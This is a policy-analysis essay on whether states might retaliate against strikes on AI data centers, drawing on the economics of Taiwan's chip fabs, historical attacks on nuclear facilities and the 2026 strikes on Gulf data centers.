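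TSMC might rebuild faster in Taiwan, where it has its suppliers and most experienced engineers. But it would need to replace many fabs at once, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A reasonable guess is that the first replacement fabs would take three to five years, and full recovery longer. The largest AI data centers, by comparison, generally take less than two years to build.

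### Losing chips and losing the supply of chips

Stopping a fab leaves existing chips intact but cuts off the supply of new ones. Because AI companies add so much compute every year, losing that supply soon matters more than losing the chips a missile would destroy in a data center.

Suppose A has 75 units of compute and is on course to double its total every year. It needs 75 new units in the first year, 150 in the second and 300 in the third, and Taiwan supplies 90% of them. B can either destroy one campus that holds 5 units or stop the Taiwanese fabs.

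| What happens to A | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| B destroys a 5-unit campus | 70 | 145 | 295 | 595 |
| B stops the fabs for one year | 75 | 82.5 | 232.5 | 532.5 |
| B stops the fabs for three years | 75 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 127.5 |

Three years after losing the campus, A's compute is less than 1 percent below what it would have been. If the fabs stay shut, it is almost 80 percent below. The one-year stoppage is more like a blockade, in which China stops chip exports but leaves the fabs intact. A then has about 11 percent less compute, if TSMC can return to its planned output immediately.

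B can gain on A even if it needs Taiwan too. Suppose B starts with 15 units, would also double its stock every year with the fabs running, and gets half its new chips from Taiwan. After three years without the fabs, B has 67.5 units instead of 120, but A's lead has shrunk from 5:1 to less than 2:1.

These figures exaggerate the effect on AI itself. A would move chips from less important work to training, keep old chips running longer and look for more efficient algorithms. In every row of the table where B stops the fabs, A still has more compute after a year than at the start. If B fears a model that A will finish training in six months, bombing a fab in Taiwan would not delay it. The fabs are a better target for a government that wants to punish A or slow it down over several years.

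### What holds China back

China also needs Taiwan's fabs. About a third of its chips come from Taiwan, according to Asia Times. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), put China's self-sufficiency in chips at roughly 16 percent in 2023, when it was importing more than $400 billion of chips a year. According to the article, a blockade or invasion would cause a worldwide depression. A depression would hurt China badly, since it ran a $1.2 trillion trade surplus in 2025.

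The idea that these losses protect Taiwan is known as the "silicon shield." CFR is skeptical of it because China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips and, in CFR's view, would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the consequences. That is a good argument about invasion, but it applies less well to retaliation, because a government that would accept a depression to prevent Taiwan's permanent separation might not accept one to avenge an attack on a data center.

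China's claim to Taiwan is a second restraint on attacking the factories. Templeman writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees Taiwan mainly as a question of sovereignty and the party's own legitimacy, and still has some reason to think that time is on its side. Almost nobody in Taiwan wants to join China on the terms it offers now, but about 40 percent would support unification if China were as prosperous and democratic as Taiwan. Bombing Taiwan's most important industry would presumably destroy much of that potential support, along with factories that China regards as its own.

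So an attack on the fabs alone would be a strange choice. China would suffer many of the consequences of an invasion, including sanctions, lost trade and Taiwanese hatred, and still not have Taiwan. Attacking the fabs makes more sense as part of a war that China has already decided to fight for the island. The American strike on China's data center would then at most trigger that war.

The third restraint is the risk of war with the United States, which deliberately leaves unclear whether it would defend Taiwan. Templeman thinks neither country is willing to fight the other to change Taiwan's status. Some American writers oppose fighting for the fabs. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, says that protecting them can't justify military intervention. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that losing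 the chips would be far less damaging than a war between great powers.

Opinions like these could encourage China to doubt American resolve. In the scenario, though, the United States has just bombed China, so Chinese leaders would find it hard to believe that Washington would avoid a fight. But the threat of war would also deter them less, because they would no longer have a peace to preserve. Of the three restraints, an American first strike would weaken this one most.

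### Whether export controls leave China less to lose

If fear of losing Taiwanese chips restrains China, refusing to sell it those chips could weaken the restraint. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) develops this argument in detail. It argues that China is deterred by the whole supply network behind TSMC, including ASML's machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. China couldn't capture that network by invading Taiwan. But export controls have forced it to start developing its own replacements, and the closer it gets, the less it would lose by going to war.

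Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are more worried about timing. As long as American companies can buy TSMC's best chips and Chinese companies can't, stopping the fabs would hurt the United States more than China. They don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, so China might want to act before then.

The example above shows why this is plausible. If controls had already forced B to make all its own chips, and it could still double its compute every year, B would have 120 units after three years without the fabs, and A would have 127.5. The gain is greatest for a country that has already lost access to Taiwan's chips and learned to do without them.

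China hasn't reached that position. The strictest American controls cover advanced chips and the tools for making them, but China still buys large numbers of ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances. Pham and Scholten themselves cite estimates that China won't have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030.

Export controls on chipmaking equipment may keep China dependent on foreign chips for longer. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, asked whether the United States and its partners should restrict this equipment more widely for that reason, while acknowledging that doing so could be costly. On this view, refusing to sell China finished chips gives it less to lose in Taiwan, whereas refusing to sell it the equipment keeps it buying chips from abroad.

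The United States has also relaxed some of its controls. It lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and later cleared the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to around ten Chinese companies. Bresnick (2026) worries in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that this gives up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. But China has more to lose by attacking TSMC if China's AI companies are again among its customers.

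China's behavior so far gives the theory little support. China hasn't attacked Taiwan in the four years since the Biden administration introduced its sweeping chip controls, although many other things could explain that. Templeman dates the rise in Chinese military activity around Taiwan to 2016, when Tsai Ing-wen became president, well before those controls. He attributes the rise to politics in Taiwan and Washington.

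Export controls therefore probably have little effect on whether China goes to war over Taiwan. They could have more effect on what China attacks if it has already decided to retaliate against the United States, because they determine which side would suffer more if Taiwan's chip factories stopped production.

Pham and Scholten's network also protects the fabs only from capture, because they wouldn't work for an invader without foreign parts and software. It wouldn't deter a government that only wants to cut off American supplies, since disabling the fabs would achieve that.

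### American proposals to disable the fabs

Americans have themselves discussed destroying TSMC's fabs to stop China from getting them. The best-known proposal is McKinney and Harris's *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. They doubted that the United States could still deter an invasion by threatening war and wanted to make Taiwan "unwantable" instead.

McKinney and Harris's main idea was to convince China that an invasion would destroy TSMC's facilities, perhaps using a mechanism that would go off automatically once the invasion was confirmed. The United States would prepare to evacuate the engineers, and Taiwan would announce plans to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including one in Shanghai. They compared the plan to Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded. They admitted that the Taiwanese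 would have "grave concerns" and that China might not believe the threat, but thought that a war between the United States and China would be far worse for Taiwan.

In 2023, Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, also called for destroying the fabs if China invaded. He compared it to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, after France had surrendered to Germany. That May, Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned the idea of warning China that the United States would "blow up TSMC," though he said he wasn't recommending it.

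Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defense minister, replied that the armed forces wouldn't tolerate anyone else blowing up the island's facilities. TSMC's position is that destroying its fabs would be unnecessary. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force," because the fabs can't run without a constant supply of foreign parts, software and expertise. Pham and Scholten add that ASML and TSMC have reportedly developed a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

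CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* agrees with Liu and points out that the United States could stop the fabs simply by withholding equipment and repairs. It also argues that talk of destroying them makes Taiwanese people trust the United States less and weakens their will to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raises the more immediate problem that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips to build missiles.

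In the 2021 article, the United States and Taiwan would plan the destruction together, but McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, describes the proposal as one for Taiwan to threaten to destroy its own machinery. The difference matters if China looks for a precedent, because a government that destroys its own factories during an invasion, as Sweden threatened to do with its mines, sets no precedent for foreigners to bomb them.

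O'Brien's comparison is more useful to China. Britain sank French ships to keep them from an enemy, killing more than a thousand sailors of a country that had been its ally weeks earlier. If the United States may destroy Taiwan's chip factories to keep them from China, China can ask why it may not destroy them to keep their chips from the United States.

If China bombed Taiwan's chip factories, it could defend itself by citing American proposals to destroy them, but this wouldn't persuade many governments. Washington would have a fairly good answer. O'Brien was out of office, the US government never adopted the idea, and everyone who proposed it was discussing what to do after a Chinese invasion. China would also be carrying out a plan it had condemned. In March 2023 its foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused the United States of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan."

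### Punishing Taiwan for an American strike

If the United States struck China's data centers, China's right of self-defense against the United States wouldn't obviously cover an attack on Taiwan's chip factories, because Taiwan would have done nothing to China. China would object that Taiwan isn't a separate country, but then it would be bombing people it considers Chinese because of something the United States did.

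China could also argue that Taiwan had taken sides. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung wrote in November 2026 that the United States is competing with China for dominance in superintelligence and that Taiwan is on the American team, as reported in China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). In January, the United States and Taiwan had signed a joint statement on secure chip supplies. Taiwan has also imposed its own export controls.

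None of this amounts to an attack on China, and Taiwan would probably have had no say in the American strike. Lin had good reason to write as he did, since Taiwan relies on American protection and wants Washington to feel that it needs the island. But the more American AI depends on Taiwan, the more China gains by attacking the fabs. The State Department responded to Lin's article by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and welcoming TSMC's investment in Arizona, neither of which is a promise to defend the island.

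Nobody knows whether the Arizona fabs will make such a promise more likely. Goldstein fears that TSMC's investment will give Americans a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan and so help draw them into a war. Pham and Scholten expect the reverse, because a country that can make its own chips has less reason to fight for someone else's. Their argument seems stronger for the 2030s, once the newer fabs are running. For the next few years, the United States will have TSMC's investment but still depend on chips made in Taiwan.

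An attack on TSMC would damage the economies of other bystanders besides Taiwan, because TSMC supplies more than 500 companies, whose products range from phones to cars. The Gulf states had a similar experience on a smaller scale in 2026, when Iran hit data centers on their territory during its war with the United States and Israel. Many governments might sympathize with China after an American strike on its data center, but they would have much less sympathy if China's response shut down their own car factories.

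China can put pressure on American industry without a military strike. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, and Bresnick writes that its export restrictions "spooked" Washington into seeking a truce over technology. Cutting off rare earths again would be slower and less dramatic than destroying a chip factory, and American companies would eventually find other suppliers. But it would mainly hurt the United States, and China could reverse it if Washington backed down.

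## Attacks on nuclear programs and how their targets responded

States have bombed and sabotaged rivals' nuclear facilities for much the same reason that a state might attack a rival's AI data centers, which is to keep the rival from getting a decisive technology. The targets often responded, but rarely by attacking the other side's nuclear facilities. Iraq seems to be the only one that did, and it waited years each time.

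| Attack | What the attacker said | What happened to the attacker's own nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|
| Iran on Osirak, Iraq, 1980 | Played the raid down | Iraq bombed Bushehr between 1984 and 1988 |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Called it self-defense | Iraq fired missiles toward Dimona in 1991, with no reported damage |
| Iraq on Bushehr, Iran, 1984–1988 | Denied it | No known Iranian attack in return |
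| US-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Listed the sites among its wartime targets | Iraq couldn't reach American sites |
| Israel on a suspected reactor in Syria, 2007 | Said almost nothing | No known attack |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Israel claimed an imminent threat | No known damage, though Iran hit other targets |

### Two raids on the same reactor

France sold Iraq the Osirak reactor in 1976, and Iraq was still building it near Baghdad when the Iran–Iraq war began. On September 30, 1980, eight days into the war, two Iranian jets bombed the site. The CIA reported that they had hit only secondary buildings, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012), a blog post from an American archive of declassified documents. Iran also played down the raid, and one of its pilots compared the bombs to a sack of rocks. But about 400 French staff then left Iraq, which interrupted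 work on the reactor.

Iraq didn't raise the raid at the United Nations that year, and it may not have known whom to blame. Some newspapers reported that Israel was responsible, but the CIA rejected those reports. The Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein and Senior Iraqi Officials Discussing the Conflict with Iran* (1980) summarizes a meeting that October at which Saddam and his officials discussed attacks on the reactor by Israeli fighters. If the summary is accurate, they blamed Israel for a raid by a neighbor they were already fighting. If B had several enemies, it could likewise blame the wrong country, even for a missile strike.

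On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the reactor. The Israeli government's announcement the next day, which NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 84179* (2023) summarizes, said that Iraq intended the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel and would soon have it running. Prime Minister Menachem Begin added that bombing it after that would have spread radiation over Baghdad. Israel justified the strike with these claims about Iraq, not with Iran's raid nine months earlier. Unconfirmed Iranian accounts say that Iran gave Israel photographs of the site.

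The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981), which passed unanimously, condemned Israel's raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress" and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the resolution did not penalize Israel or authorize Iraq to use force. The United States voted for it and briefly delayed delivery of some fighter jets to Israel, then fought off attempts to suspend Israel from the IAEA.

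Iraq had the law and most of the world on its side, as B would in the scenario, but it was fighting Iran, and Israel's reactor at Dimona was far away. Iraq responded mainly by trying harder to build a bomb. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024) describes Iraq's program before the raid as civilian and far from producing weapons, and argues that the attack accelerated it.

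Analysts disagree about whether Israel's raid on Osiraq gained it time. The National Interest's *How Israel and Iran Teamed up to Crush Iraq's Nuclear Bomb Program* says the raid set Iraq back by a decade, but that Saddam then began a larger program in hardened underground facilities. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If Reiter is right, Israel destroyed a weak route to the bomb and pushed Iraq toward better ones. A could make the same mistake by bombing a visible commercial data center and driving B's government to start a secret military project.

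Iraq eventually attacked Dimona. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Baghdad Radio announced that three rockets had scored "destructive strikes" there, though nobody in Israel reported any damage. An Israeli officer said Iraq wanted to show it could "strike back for what we did to their nuclear reactor," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scuds Can't Harm Nuclear Reactor Targeted by Baghdad, Israel Insists* (1991). Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Warfare* (2009), doubts that this was a serious attempt, because the missiles were too inaccurate and seem to have carried no explosives.

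Iraq may have had motives other than the 1981 raid for attacking Dimona. The United States and its allies had been bombing Iraq's nuclear sites for weeks by then, and Iraq could reach Dimona but not an American reactor. If Iraq was responding to that bombing, Israel was partly a substitute target for the United States, as Taiwan's chip factories might be in a war over AI.

Israel itself is the clearest example of a state treating the 1981 raid as a precedent. Ireland's representative warned the UN Security Council at the time that Israel "claims a right to act similarly in future," and Israel went on to bomb a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The Israeli research institute INSS still discusses this policy as the Begin Doctrine. So a strike might do more to license the attacker's next strike than to license the target's reply.

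### Iraq's raids on Bushehr

Iraq bombed Iran's half-built nuclear power plant at Bushehr seven times between 1984 and 1988, according to *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a paper from the US National Defense University. Iran had bombed an Iraqi reactor three and a half years before the first of these raids. Iraq may have been retaliating, but the long delay casts doubt on that, and there are several other explanations.

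*Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* suggests that Iraq attacked Iran's Bushehr plant because it feared an Iranian bomb, just as Israel had feared an Iraqi one. Rodman, writing in the Times of Israel, thinks Iraq's pilots may simply have seen a promising target. The National Interest says that Saddam was unwilling to retaliate against Israel directly and attacked Iran's plant instead. If his government still believed that Israel had carried out the 1980 raid, the attack on Bushehr can't have been a reply to that raid.

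Iran offered some evidence that Iraq had a more ordinary wartime motive. It told the IAEA that Iraq's ambassador in Bonn had called the plant an important project for Iran and therefore a target for air attack. Iraq denied that the ambassador or any of his staff had said this.

Iraq never admitted to the raids on Bushehr, so it never justified them. In 1984 it told the IAEA that Iran's account of the first one was "a clear fabrication." In the IAEA's *Statement Made by the Governor from Iraq in the Board of Governors* (1987), Iraq said that it had always kept its commitment not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities, and pointed out that Bushehr lay in a war zone. That September it circulated a paper by the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, *The need for international agreement prohibiting armed attacks against nuclear installations* (1987), which opened with Israel's raid. Two months later,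 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Repelled Attack, Iraq Says; Iran Reactor Reported Hit*, Iranian media reported that Iraqi warplanes had bombed Bushehr again and killed 11 people, including a West German engineer.

Iraq had a good reason to deny the raids, because it was still using Israel's attack to win support abroad and couldn't defend its own raids without weakening its complaint against Israel. Similarly, if B openly destroyed A's data center, it would find it harder to keep denouncing A for destroying B's, so a government that wants to keep its complaint credible may retaliate secretly or choose a different kind of target.

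It was Iran, the victim, that invoked the earlier raid. In an April 1984 letter to the IAEA's director general, reproduced in the agency's *Correspondence Between the President of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (1984), Iran complained that the Iraqis had "followed the precedent set by the Israeli arch criminals." It didn't mention its own raid on Osirak. In the IAEA's *Request by the Resident Representative of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1987), Iran dated the history of armed attacks on nuclear facilities from June 1981.

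Iran got much less sympathy than Iraq had. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, refused to call an emergency meeting in 1984. He noted that Bushehr was unfinished and contained no nuclear material that an attack could release. Iran asked in reply whether the Iraqis had checked this before they fired. Iran later complained to the United Nations that it had warned the IAEA that Iraq would attack again if it went unpunished.

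In February 1987, Iran announced that it had moved nuclear material into the plant. This removed one reason for ignoring the raids and, at least in theory, made another attack more dangerous. Iraq bombed the plant again that November. Iran warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran* reported that nuclear experts dismissed the claim.

Israel's raid was a surprise attack on a reactor under IAEA safeguards by a country outside the war, whereas Iraq was one side in a long war that governments mostly wanted to end. If the same pattern holds for data centers, B will win more support after a peacetime strike by A than after one of many strikes in a war.

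After Israel's raid in 2007, Syria told the United Nations that the attack had caused no damage, didn't ask for a Security Council meeting, and quickly cleared the site. It had been building the facility there in secret, in violation of its agreement with the IAEA, so a protest would have drawn attention to its own conduct. Israel said almost nothing about the raid either, so Syria's government came under little pressure to avenge it.

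### June 2025

Iran threatened to retaliate in kind before Israel attacked its nuclear sites in 2025. On June 9, its Supreme National Security Council said stolen intelligence would allow Iran to strike Israel's "hidden nuclear facilities" immediately if Israel attacked Iran's, according to a report carried by SpaceWar. Israel began bombing four days later. On June 22, the United States joined and hit the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, as L'Orient Today's *Nuclear sites in the Middle East targeted in the past* recounts.

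Israel wrote to the United Nations (2025) that its operation aimed to neutralize an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear weapon and missile programs. In *Letter dated 13 June 2025*, Iran's ambassador, Iravani (2025), called it an "unlawful act of aggression" against peaceful facilities. The legal argument was much the same as in 1981, but this time the Security Council condemned nobody. The United States, which had voted against Israel in 1981, was now one of the attackers and could veto any resolution.

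Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. They hit homes, an oil refinery in Haifa, a hospital in Beersheba and the Weizmann Institute of Science, a research center south of Tel Aviv. There is no public evidence that they damaged the reactor at Dimona. The strike on the Weizmann Institute was perhaps the closest to a response in kind, since Israel had killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists.

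On June 23, Iran responded to the American strikes on its nuclear sites by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. It said it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs, but it did not strike the same kind of target. It gave advance warning, and nobody died. A ceasefire followed within a day.

Iran may have left Dimona alone because it couldn't get enough missiles through Israel's defenses, because Israel has nuclear weapons, or because it didn't want to spread radiation over the region. Whatever the reason, it did not carry out its public threat. When Israel struck the reactor at Arak in the 2026 war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened industrial companies linked to Israel and the United States, according to Annahar's *Iran reports third attack near Bushehr nuclear plant*.

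Iran also went back to the IAEA, using the debate on protecting nuclear facilities at the agency's September 2025 conference to draw attention to the June strikes. *Echoes of the past*, by the British security think tank BASIC, compares this with Iran's letters to Blix in the 1980s.

### Stuxnet and the attacks on banks and oil

When the sabotage was covert, Iran had to work out what had happened before it could respond. The Stuxnet worm made the centrifuges at Natanz change speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The usual estimate is that it destroyed about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010. Researchers discovered the worm only after a programming error let it spread beyond the plant.

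The New York Times reported in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. According to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), the Times also reported that President Barack Obama worried that admitting to such attacks could help other countries, terrorists or hackers "to justify their own attacks." Obama seems to have thought that secrecy could keep the operation from becoming a precedent, and secrecy did deny other governments an official American statement to quote. But it did not stop Iran from retaliating, since Iran could decide for itself who was responsible.

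In August 2012, an attack on Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, wiped data from more than 30,000 computers, according to The Hill's *Snowden file*. Around the same time, attackers began flooding the websites of American banks with so much traffic that customers couldn't use them. US officials blamed Iran for both.

The best evidence about Iran's motives is an April 2013 memo from the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, prepared for a meeting with its British counterpart, the agency wrote that intercepted communications showed the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector." Senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. The NSA's explanation implied that Western governments had helped provoke attacks on American companies, so the agency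 had no obvious reason to share it with the British unless it believed it.

In the memo, the NSA linked the Aramco attack to a similar cyberattack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, and wrote that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others." On this account, Iran copied that attack four months later and aimed it at a rival oil producer that was also an American partner. Stuxnet is a less likely model because it sabotaged machinery without destroying data.

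The attribution to Iran isn't certain. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky Lab thought errors in the Aramco malware pointed to activists rather than a government. The evidence for the bank attacks is stronger, because in 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians with them and said they had worked for the Revolutionary Guards.

Sanctions are the main alternative explanation, and they fit the choice of targets better than Stuxnet does. In March 2012 the SWIFT payment network cut off many Iranian banks, and in July a European embargo on Iranian oil took full effect. The attacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company began the next month, more than two years after most of the damage at Natanz. That is a long time to wait if Iran wanted only to avenge Stuxnet.

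The NSA's phrase "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" could cover both sanctions and sabotage, and Iran had little reason to treat them separately, since both had the same purpose. The memo also records that Iran had found more Western spying tools on its networks in 2012 and 2013. Iran was most likely responding to the whole campaign, with sanctions making banks and oil the natural targets. Stuxnet probably mattered more for what it taught Iran than for the grievance it created.

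Cyberattacks therefore carry a risk for A that missiles don't. If A damages B's training run with malicious code, B may recover the code and learn how to use it against A. B could also aim it at something other than an AI project. Iran attacked private companies that were easier to reach and left American nuclear facilities alone.

### India and Pakistan's agreement

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, but on December 31, 1988, they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. It took effect in January 1991. It forbids either country from carrying out, encouraging or taking part in any action meant to damage a nuclear installation in the other. It covers reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material, whether civilian or military.

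On January 1 each year, India and Pakistan exchange lists of the nuclear installations covered by their agreement. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they have done so since 1992 (*Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities*, 2026). The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR (*India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026).

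The agreement came out of a period when Pakistan had reason to fear a raid like the one on Osirak. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* reports that Begin was worried about Pakistan's nuclear program as well as Iraq's, and that the Indian politician Subramaniam Swamy said Israel had asked him in 1982 to sound out India's leaders. In 1983, Pakistan reportedly warned India that it would bomb the nuclear complex at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay, if India bombed the enrichment plant at Kahuta.

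Each country could therefore reach installations that the other badly wanted to keep, and an attack on a working reactor could have spread radiation over a large city. Neither could expect to destroy the other's program and keep its own intact. The agreement also required little of them, because neither had to stop enriching uranium or let inspectors in. They gave up only the option of attacking, which was worth much less if the other side could attack too.

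In 1981, Israel could reach Osirak far more easily than Iraq could reach Dimona, so the two were not equally exposed. Iran and Iraq could reach each other, but by the time Iraq began bombing Bushehr, it had already lost Osirak, its most important reactor, and had less to fear from retaliation. These cases support the idea behind MAIM that vulnerability to attack restrains states only when both have something to lose.

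The agreement seems to have survived the fighting of May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days. Indian strikes hit an air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rumors spread that India had also hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the IAEA said no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. According to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026), the two governments exchanged their lists the following January even though relations were still frozen.

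That is encouraging, but both countries now have nuclear weapons, and that alone may explain why they avoided each other's reactors in such a short conflict. The agreement's clearest contribution is probably that each side knows where the other's installations are and can't easily claim to have hit one by mistake.

### How data centers differ

A and B would have many more targets to choose from than the countries in these cases. In 1981 Israel had one reactor that mattered to Iraq, and it was hard to reach. A large AI power has dozens of important data centers at home and others abroad, so B can choose one within reach that A might not go to war over. Iran couldn't bomb an American reactor in 2025, but American companies had data centers just across the Gulf. Retaliation in kind against nuclear sites may therefore have been rare more because countries lacked suitable targets than because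 they held back.

Most data centers belong to companies and serve the public, so B's government also couldn't pretend, as Syria did, that nothing important had happened. Customers would want an explanation, and voters might want revenge. A's data centers serve the public too, so B's reply would hurt A's banks and hospitals as well as its AI developers, and would give customers in other countries a reason to object.

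The risk of releasing radiation gives a working reactor some protection, though Iraq bombed Bushehr even after Iran announced that it had moved nuclear material there. That risk also encouraged Israel to attack Osirak before it was fueled. A data center has no similar protection, and bombing B's would not become more dangerous to people nearby as a training run progressed. A therefore has no such deadline and could use the time to gather better evidence, but it also has one less reason to hold back once the data center is running.

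A data center can also be useful in a war that has nothing to do with AI. States have attacked reactors mainly for fear of what they might produce later, since an unfinished reactor does little for an army. But B's generals might want to destroy A's data center because A's air force depends on it now, whether or not A has ever struck one of B's data centers.

A promise like India and Pakistan's not to attack each other's nuclear installations would be harder to write for data centers. A short list can cover a country's nuclear installations, which rarely change purpose, whereas a data center can switch from running a company's chatbot to military planning on the same chips. After 1981, governments argued for more than a decade about a worldwide ban on attacking nuclear facilities without agreeing on one. Pakistan and most developing countries wanted to protect every facility, while Sweden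 and the Netherlands feared that this would shelter weapons programs. A ban on attacking data centers would face the same objection, and neither rival is likely to spare a data center that is helping to direct missiles at its own cities.

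## The 2026 Iran war and the strikes on Gulf data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The first attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other political and military figures, according to Statement's *Middle East*. Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring countries, and on March 1 its drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The earliest report of a data center being bombed in Iran dates from four days later. Iran therefore seems to have hit a data center first, although the United States and Israel had started the war.

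### The order of the strikes

Amazon first reported that "objects" had struck one of its UAE data centers at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1 and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. That was 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, so RUSI probably misread the time zone when it said the drones came before sunrise. RUSI argues more convincingly that Iran very likely aimed at the UAE data centers, because the drones could easily hit such large buildings and Iran had been striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely.

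Iran's aim in Bahrain is less clear. A drone came down near a third Amazon data center there and damaged it, as Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Klonowska and Schmitt, in Just Security, couldn't tell whether the drone had narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

Whatever happened that day, Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain deliberately a month later. On March 31, the Revolutionary Guards named 18 American companies as targets. On April 1, Iran struck the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that houses Amazon equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center*. The Guards claimed responsibility for that attack and said they had also hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Oracle and the local authorities denied the Dubai claim, Statement reports.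 AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, says air defenses shot something down and falling shrapnel slightly damaged an Oracle building.

Less is known about the strikes on Tehran. Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers, researchers at Queen's University Belfast, write in Opinio Juris that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers there on March 5 "in response" to the attacks on Amazon. They cite no American or Israeli statement of that motive, and both countries were already bombing the city. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* gives the same number, citing the nonprofit Holistic Resilience.

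On March 11, a missile hit a building on Tehran's Haghani Street owned by Bank Sepah, one of Iran's largest state-owned banks. Georgia Tech calls the building a data center and says American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. According to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026), the missile destroyed the bank's digital security center while it was processing soldiers' pay. IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) calls the building an ordinary branch. Iran International adds that online banking at Sepah and another large bank was already in its second day of disruption, so the missile can't explain the whole outage.

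Iran struck data centers first, whether the first Tehran data center was hit on March 5 or March 11. The main doubt concerns cyberattacks. RUSI says American and Israeli attacks on Iran's civilian infrastructure included physical and cyber attacks on its digital systems, but doesn't date them, so some could have come before March 1.

### What the strikes damaged

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones," which are physically separate and have their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to keep the region running. On March 1, Iran disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. Separate zones protect well against a fire or a power failure, which rarely affects two zones on the same day, but much less well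 against an enemy that can reach several at once.

*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the strikes interrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. Two days later, Amazon's main storage service was accepting new data more reliably but still couldn't dependably retrieve existing data, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. The disruption to banks and other services lasted more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The data centers took far longer to recover, and Klonowska and Schmitt found the ones in the UAE still impaired on March 11.

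Some of the damage came from the water used to put out the fires. Amazon later told customers to move whatever they could to other regions and warned that repairs would take months. It also suspended some billing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

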